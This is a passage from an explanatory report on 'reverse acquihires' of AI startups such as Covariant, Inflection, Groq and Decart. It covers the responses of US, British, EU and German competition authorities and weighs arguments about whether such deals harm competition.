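The charge that Covariant was kept alive only for the payment does not fit the company that Stinson and Zhang took over in September 2024, which had customers, a product and about three quarters of its staff. The charge could have become true later. But a company kept alive for that reason would have had little reason to continue after the autumn of 2025, so renewed customer contracts or a regular payroll from 2026 would be strong evidence against the charge.

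The payment itself proves little, because buyers often hold back part of a price to give the seller a reason to keep cooperating. The money would also have been useful to a company that meant to carry on. At a guessed cost of $250,000 per employee a year, $20 million would pay 120 people for eight months.

A milder version of the charge, that the deal made it harder for Covariant to grow, is more plausible. Covariant had lost its best-known researchers, and the contract allegedly restricted its future sales and licenses, with penalties payable to Amazon. A license to one of Amazon's competitors would be the best evidence against this version, since Amazon maintains that Covariant is free to make other deals. The absence of such a license would be harder to interpret, because Covariant might have found no customer or lacked the researchers to support one.

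Of the startups in the three similar deals of 2024, Inflection and Adept carried on as smaller firms serving businesses, though it is unclear how they have done since. After the Adept deal, Amazon founded its AGI Lab, the research group associated with Adept. The Decoder reported that Amazon had closed the lab by the time it scaled back the Nova models in 2026. Meanwhile, Amazon gave more resources to the research group led by Covariant's former chief scientist.

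Character.AI had the worst outcome. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, a little over two years after Google hired its founders. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The bid is not directly comparable to the $2.7 billion Google paid in 2024, because much of Google's money went to investors and the bidder was buying only what remained. Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, which could have ruined the company even if its founders had stayed. Covariant, which sells software to warehouses, has no comparable risk.

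## How have competition authorities responded to such deals?

US authorities have opened inquiries into several reverse acquihires since 2024 and warned companies about the practice, but in 2026 they were still debating whether their reporting rules cover it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went further in 2024, when it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, though one that did not harm competition.

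The FTC confirmed that it was reviewing the whistleblower's complaint about Covariant, but the outcome is unclear. On February 4, 2026, three Democratic senators asked the FTC and the DOJ to scrutinize reverse acquihires and to block or reverse any that broke the law. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), discusses six deals, including Amazon's with Adept, but not the one with Covariant. This omission weakly suggests that no public case existed by then, since the senators listed the agencies' inquiries into other deals from 2024. But US agencies often investigate without announcing it, so the review could have ended quietly or still be open.

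### Inquiries in the United States

According to a June 2024 Wall Street Journal report cited in the senators' letter, the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid merger review. In July the FTC asked Amazon for more details about its Adept deal, as Hu, Bensinger and Godoy reported in *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says*. In their letter, the senators attribute this informal inquiry to a complaint that Warren and two colleagues had made about the deal days before the news came out. Hu and colleagues instead linked the request to the FTC's growing concern about AI deals and its wider review of partnerships between large technology companies and startups, so the FTC may well have asked without the senators' prompting.

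Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the DOJ was looking into Google's deal with Character.AI, and in February 2026 the senators described that inquiry as still under way.

The DOJ is also examining a much larger deal between Nvidia and Groq, which designs inference chips, the chips that run trained AI models. In December 2025 they announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other employees. In a letter asking Nvidia for the terms, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion. Reuters later reported $17 billion, and it is unclear whether the two figures cover the same things.

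The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, which relays a September 2026 New York Times report, says the DOJ sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The DOJ could seek fines but is considered unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Fines alone would hardly deter a company of Nvidia's size, since even a full year of HSR penalties at the 2024 rate would total only about 0.1% of $20 billion.

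Nvidia says that it did not acquire Groq and that Groq remains an independent business, according to Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia Groq Deal*. The Next Web reports that Nvidia made a similar deal with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion to license its "model factory" and hiring 109 of its staff, and suggests that the pattern may matter more to regulators than any single deal. The pattern shows that Nvidia likes this structure but not why, since a company would also repeat a structure it preferred for commercial reasons.

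### Warnings and a possible new rule

In a January 2026 interview, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to look very closely" at acquihires. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), the FTC wanted to know whether companies had to report AI acquihires, and whether some unreported ones broke the rule against structuring a deal to avoid reporting. Ferguson ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said the FTC might issue guidance in the coming months.

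According to *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, by the law firm Mintz, Ferguson also acknowledged the main legal difficulty, deciding when an acquihire includes stock or assets. Mintz found little public guidance or litigation on the question at that point. It was unsure whether the FTC would bring cases, given the Trump administration's preference for light regulation of AI.

Two FTC officials used stronger language in March. On March 19, a senior staff member argued that reverse acquihires are clearly acquisitions of assets covered by US antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Together, these claims nearly make a case under Rule 801.90, which requires both a purpose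 of avoiding review and an underlying reportable acquisition. But officials' speeches do not bind courts, and the staff member may have been referring to the Clayton Act's ban on harmful acquisitions rather than to the HSR Act.

The agencies were more tentative in writing. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued jointly with the DOJ, describes an "uptick" in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor, including some that leave the startup "intact but not competitively viable". The request names no companies, but this description closely resembles the whistleblower's allegation about Covariant. The agencies also ask whether the current HSR rules "adequately capture" acquihires and licensing agreements.

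The comment period ended on May 26, 2026, and it is unclear whether the agencies have proposed a rule since. Any such rule would probably face a lawsuit, as the FTC's new HSR filing form did. A federal court in Texas threw out the form in February 2026 in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, and the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the FTC's appeal. That case was about how much information companies must provide, not which deals they must report.

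### Why Britain treated a hired team as a business

British law gives the CMA more freedom to review such deals than the HSR Act gives the US agencies. The Enterprise Act 2002 applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control, and it defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. The CMA can therefore review a deal even if the startup remains legally independent. Under the CMA's existing guidance, a transfer of employees alone could be enough, but according to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not applied this to an acquihire of this kind before Microsoft–Inflection.

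The law excludes "bare assets", such as equipment and workers that do not amount to a business. To decide whether the deal went beyond bare assets, the CMA asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have got by hiring and buying on the open market. If so, the CMA asked whether the extra value came from these people and this technology having already worked together.

Microsoft argued that it had hired people and licensed technology but had not acquired a business. It said that each employee had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, that no minimum number had to accept, and that some stayed or went elsewhere. It also said that the license only protected the new employees from being sued for using what they knew, and that Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi, and could license its technology to anyone. Amazon defended the Covariant deal with similar arguments.

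The CMA rejected the argument, largely because AI models become obsolete quickly, so the rights to a model lose their value unless a capable team keeps developing it. Microsoft had hired almost all of a team with established projects, shared know-how and habits of working together. That team could start on Microsoft's products at once, which the same number of strangers could not have done.

Microsoft also hired Inflection's staff more as a group than it had suggested. It made its offers only after Inflection and its shareholders had waived their legal claims. Afterwards, Inflection's new staff needed help from former employees who now worked at Microsoft. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the license.

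This partly answers the objection that two companies can have the same know-how at once, because hardly anyone who had it stayed at Inflection.

The CMA also had to show that Microsoft and Inflection together supplied at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK, because Inflection's UK sales were too small to meet the alternative test. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and counted visits to OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it considered that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. The combined share was between 60 and 70 percent, and Inflection accounted for no more than 5 percentage points of it.

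That small contribution helps explain why the CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024. Pi had few British users and had failed to attract many more. Competitors did not regard its distinguishing feature, emotional intelligence, as a serious threat, and the CMA thought they could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if users came to value them. Inflection had also planned to supply its underlying model to businesses, but no potential customer identified anything that made it more attractive than established competitors' models. The CMA therefore found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition.

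The decision may not be a good precedent for Covariant, because Covariant kept most of its staff. The law allows part of a business's activities to count as an enterprise, so the CMA could perhaps have treated Covariant's research group as one. But it would also have had to identify a product or service that both companies supplied or bought in Britain, and Amazon mainly used its warehouse robots itself.

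Timing was another obstacle. The CMA normally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes public, so its deadline for Covariant would have been the end of December 2024. The whistleblower's allegations did not become public until January 2025.

### The European Union and Germany

The Next Web argues that EU merger rules may not cover a license followed by a round of hiring, because neither step on its own is a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger. But in the Inflection case, the European Commission said in September 2024 that the two steps together did amount to a concentration, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position.

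The Commission still could not review the deal. Inflection's sales were below the EU thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to step in, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reached a similar result that November. It said that hiring a company's staff can fall under merger control, and that the Inflection deal would have done so if Inflection had done more business in Germany. The main obstacle in Europe was therefore the startup's small size rather than the form of the deal. This obstacle is likely to come up again because many AI startups have valuable teams but few sales.

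### Larger deals, and one that needs approval

Large companies kept making such deals despite the inquiries, and the prices rose sharply. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The senators grouped this deal with the reverse acquihires, although it was not strictly one because Meta bought a stake in the company. A month later Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive license from Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant. It also hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with another co-founder and the research team.

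| Deal | Reported payment | Known official response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | FTC investigation; cleared by the CMA |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | About $25 million to Adept; investors roughly recovered $414 million | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | DOJ investigation |
| Amazon–Covariant, August 2024 | $380 million, according to the whistleblower | FTC review of the complaint |
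| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion for a 49 percent stake | Senators' request for scrutiny |
| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Senators' request for scrutiny |
| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | DOJ investigation |
| Amazon–Decart, November 2026 | $7.5 billion | Amazon says the deal needs regulatory approval |

Amazon's newest deal, announced on November 23, 2026, has a different structure. Amazon said it would buy the optimization technology of Decart, an Israeli startup, and hire the three founders with their researchers and engineers. The technology makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on different kinds of chips. Amazon did not disclose the price, but *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Bloomberg source who put it at about $7.5 billion, nearly twice Decart's reported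 valuation in May. The purchase excludes Decart's own AI models, which generate virtual environments.

Amazon is buying Decart's technology rather than licensing it, so there is little doubt that it is acquiring an asset. Amazon said the deal was subject to customary closing conditions, including regulatory approvals, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor*. It is unclear which authorities must approve the deal or whether Amazon has filed with any of them. The price is far above the HSR Act's thresholds, but the Act exempts some purchases of foreign assets, so the deal may need approval in Israel but not in the United States.

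The Decart deal suggests that Amazon will not always choose a structure that avoids review, but it does not show what Amazon's motives were in August 2024. Amazon may have changed its approach for several reasons. A non-exclusive license would have left Decart free to supply Amazon's competitors, and another AI company, Anthropic, reportedly tried to buy Decart for $6 billion before walking away in September. Amazon may also want to control software that gets more performance from its own AI chips, called Trainium. The warnings of early 2026 may also have made licenses look riskier.

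### Do these deals do harm?

Critics worry most about lost competitors. The senators argue that reverse acquihires let the largest companies absorb startups that might have challenged them, which could raise prices and slow innovation. Groq is a much better example of this than Inflection. Nvidia already dominates the market for chips that train AI models, and The Next Web describes Groq as one of the most credible independent challengers in inference chips. After the deal, Groq was raising $650 million to rebuild around its remaining staff. The CMA, at least, judged that Inflection had not been a serious competitor to Microsoft.

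The difference between the two cases supports reviewing such deals but not banning them. An authority can tell a deal like Groq's from one like Inflection's only by looking at evidence from the companies and their customers, as the CMA did. It is hard to put a team back together after a deal is done.

Critics also object that a few companies are collecting the scarce people who can build advanced AI. Defenders reply that workers should be free to take better jobs. Microsoft told the CMA that recruiting from other companies is part of a competitive labor market. The FTC has some sympathy for that principle. Proskauer's *FTC Focus Antitrust Spotlight on Acqui-Hires, Noncompetes* notes that the agency also acts against unfair noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor. Requiring companies to report every group hire would work against that aim.

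But the mobility argument is weaker when the two companies negotiate the move. An engineer who answers a job advertisement does not need the old employer to sign a waiver or sell a license. Regulators could require reports only when a large group moves under an agreement between the companies, which would exempt ordinary recruitment.

The employees left behind fare very differently from deal to deal. Within weeks of Meta's investment, Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, and many others stopped working with it because they now saw it as part of a competitor. One investor compared the company to a "gutted fish", according to the letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Cognition, another AI company, bought what was left of Windsurf in the same month as Windsurf's own deal. Google's departure from Scale AI badly hurt the people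 who worked there, but a customer that can leave so quickly probably has other suppliers, which makes lasting harm to customers less likely.

A fair assessment would compare these deals with what would otherwise have happened to the startups. Ordinary takeovers also lead to layoffs, and some startups would have run out of money. The defenders' argument about investors depends on the same comparison. Investors fund risky startups partly because a large company may one day buy them, and they may fund fewer if merger review blocks such purchases. There is some support for this argument in the case of iRobot, which struggled after its sale to Amazon fell through and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

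However, an ordinary acquisition also gives investors a way out, usually a more dependable one, because the buyer has to pay for their shares. A reverse acquihire is faster and has a better chance of going through when a regulator might have blocked an acquisition. If the regulator would have been right to block it, the investors gain from a deal that harms competition. Investors may not be the main winners either. Decart's founders stand to share $4.8 billion of the roughly $7.5 billion Amazon deal, nearly two thirds, and must stay five years to collect it all (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart's AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*).

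Finally, defenders say that large companies can put a startup's technology to better use. Decart's chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, said that Amazon offered the scale, customers and infrastructure to move faster than the startup could alone. A robotics company could plausibly benefit in the same way from joining Amazon, which owns a million robots. But a non-exclusive license could provide much of this benefit without moving the team, and a startup that kept its researchers could go on improving the technology for everyone else. The case for moving the researchers is strongest when the technology is worth little without the people who develop it, as the CMA found with AI models, but that is also when the startup loses the most from their departure.
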